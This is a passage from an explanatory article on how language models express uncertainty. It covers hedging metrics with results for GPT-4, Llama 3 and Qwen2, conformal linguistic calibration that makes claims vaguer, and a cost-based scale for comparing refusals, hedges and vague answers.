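unknown-to-uncertain rate = unknown facts expressed as uncertain / all unknown facts

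uncertain accuracy = unknown facts expressed as uncertain / all facts expressed as uncertain

known-to-correct rate = known facts stated correctly / all known facts

expression accuracy = (known facts stated correctly + unknown facts expressed as uncertain) / all facts

In long answers, a low unknown-to-uncertain rate indicates that the model suppresses uncertainty, and a low uncertain accuracy indicates that it expresses doubt in the wrong places. The share of unknown facts can be calculated from the other figures.

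| Model | Unknown facts | Unknown-to-uncertain rate | Uncertain accuracy | Known-to-correct rate | Expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6.0% | 13.8% | 87.2% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 0.8% | 40.0% | 85.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 1.1% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to express uncertainty | 38% | 40.7% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 4.0% | 57.8% | 79.9% | 41.4% |

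Without training to express doubt, the ten models in the main test, all from 2024 or earlier, each did so for at most 6% of what they didn't know.

Uncertain accuracy is easy to misread because a model that hedged at random would score the same as its share of unknown facts. GPT-4's 13.8% is therefore no better than chance, and Qwen's 57.8% is only a little better. Llama 3 70B placed its hedges best among the untrained models in the table, but it rarely hedged.

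Expression accuracy depends mostly on how much a model knows, and constant hedging can raise it. A model that hedged every fact would get a score equal to the share of facts it doesn't know. For Qwen, that would be 51%, well above its actual score of 41.4%. For a model that knows more, constant hedging lowers the score. One set of worked examples made Llama 3 8B hedge nearly everything in its short answers, including 92.1% of what it didn't know. Its known-to-correct rate fell to 13.9%, and its expression accuracy fell from 55.8% to 44.0%.

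The trained version of Llama 3 8B shows why scoring needs an explicit penalty for errors. Its expression accuracy barely moved, but its answers changed a great deal. If every fact is counted as right, wrong or uncertain, training cut right statements from about 57% to 38% of all facts and wrong ones from about 42% to 36%. With uncertain facts scored as 0, losing 19 points of right statements to avoid 6 points of wrong ones improves the score only if k, the penalty for a wrong statement, is above about 3.4. That corresponds to readers who want at least 77% confidence before they rely on a claim.

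The definition of "known" is also generous. A model that gets a fact right only 20% of the time has a 67% chance of getting it right at least once in five tries, so Yang and colleagues would usually treat the fact as known and mark a hedge as misplaced. With k = 1, a refusal from the same model would usually be scored as correct. *UNCLE* tests parametric knowledge without retrieval, so a version for RAG would have to test whether the passages settle each fact, as well as whether the model can recall it.

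### Saying something vaguer

People who are unsure of a date often give a decade or a century instead. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method, with a statistical guarantee, that similarly makes a claim vaguer until it is likely enough to be true.

Suppose a model answers the Warsaw question 100 times without passages. It gives 1816 in 45 answers, 1818 in 15, 1808 in 10, 1826 in 15 and 1915 in 15. The method starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of closeness, and a language model writes a claim to cover each set:

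| Dates covered | Answers covered | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1816 | 45 | "in 1816" |
| 1816, 1818 | 60 | "in the second half of the 1810s" |
| 1808, 1816, 1818 | 70 | "in the first two decades of the nineteenth century" |
| 1808, 1816, 1818, 1826 | 85 | "in the early nineteenth century" |
| All five | 100 | "in the nineteenth or early twentieth century" |

The 85 in the fourth row isn't the probability that the claim is true, since all of the model's answers could be wrong. The method therefore uses questions with known answers to choose how many of the model's 100 answers a claim must cover. If claims that cover at least 80 are true often enough, the cut-off is 80, and the system writes "in the early nineteenth century". A statistical test allows for the limited number of questions, so that with high probability the true error rate stays below the chosen limit.

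Jiang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, using half of each set to choose the cut-off and half to test it. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range on both sets. Simply asking Llama to be less specific worked less well, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of its confidence.

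On SimpleQA, the error limits ran from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest guaranteed only that at least 45% of claims would be true. Jiang and colleagues also report that their system is more accurate than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% on these questions. But GPT-4o had to give the exact answer, while their system could give a vaguer one without losing marks.

Unless scoring penalizes vagueness, a claim can become nearly empty. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. At successive levels, a person's birth date of "May 8, 1994" became "in the year 1994" and then "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The last version is unlikely to be marked wrong, but it gives the reader almost no information about the date.

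The method also assumes that new questions, and the passages retrieved for them in a RAG system, resemble those used to set the cut-off. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, so, like an overall ECE, it can hide differences between kinds of evidence. If the search returns only passage C and all 100 answers are "1826", the first set covers them all, and the system will state that false year, although "in the early nineteenth century" would have been true.

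### Putting the three on one scale

An evaluator can score refusals and hedges on the same scale by converting each hedge into a probability. If a wrong answer does a reader k times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the reader should rely on an answer only if its expressed certainty is above k/(1 + k). Below that threshold, the answer is worth no more to the reader than a refusal.

Suppose the system's wording on the same 500 questions conveys 94%, 70% or 60% confidence, depending on the passages it retrieves. A reader with k = 1 would rely on every answer and get a score of 300. One with k = 2 would ignore the 60% answers and get 220, and one with k = 3 would use only the 94% answers and get 190. Each of these is the best score in its column of the earlier table. Hedging well lets each reader choose which answers to rely on, whereas a system that refuses has to choose one policy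 for all of them.

Constant hedging loses this advantage. If every answer conveys 70% confidence, readers with k = 2 rely on all of them and get 200, while readers with k = 3 rely on none and get 0. The scale therefore penalises uninformative hedges, but it doesn't treat hedging itself as an error. The scores depend on reading the hedges correctly. If a judge took 70% wording to mean 80%, the score at k = 3 would change from 0 to 100.

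Vagueness needs one more number, v, for how much the vaguer claim is worth compared with the exact one. If the vaguer claim has probability q of being true, its average score is

vq − k(1 − q)

Suppose "1816" has a 60% chance of being right and "in the early nineteenth century" has a 95% chance. A correct year earns 1 point, a correct but vaguer claim earns v, and a wrong answer loses k. With k = 3 and v = 0.5, the year scores −0.60 on average, a refusal 0 and the vaguer claim 0.33. But if the reader needs a year for a plaque, the vaguer claim is useless, so v is 0, the claim scores −0.15, and a refusal is better. Once k is set, an evaluator can compare refusals and hedges, but no general rule fixes v, so the evaluator has to decide for each task what a vaguer answer is worth.

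The choice also depends on what the search finds. If it finds only passage D, a system that answers strictly from its sources should refuse. If it finds passages A, B and C, a hedged answer that mentions both dates tells the reader more than a refusal, which would discard two good sources, or a vaguer date, which would hide the disagreement.
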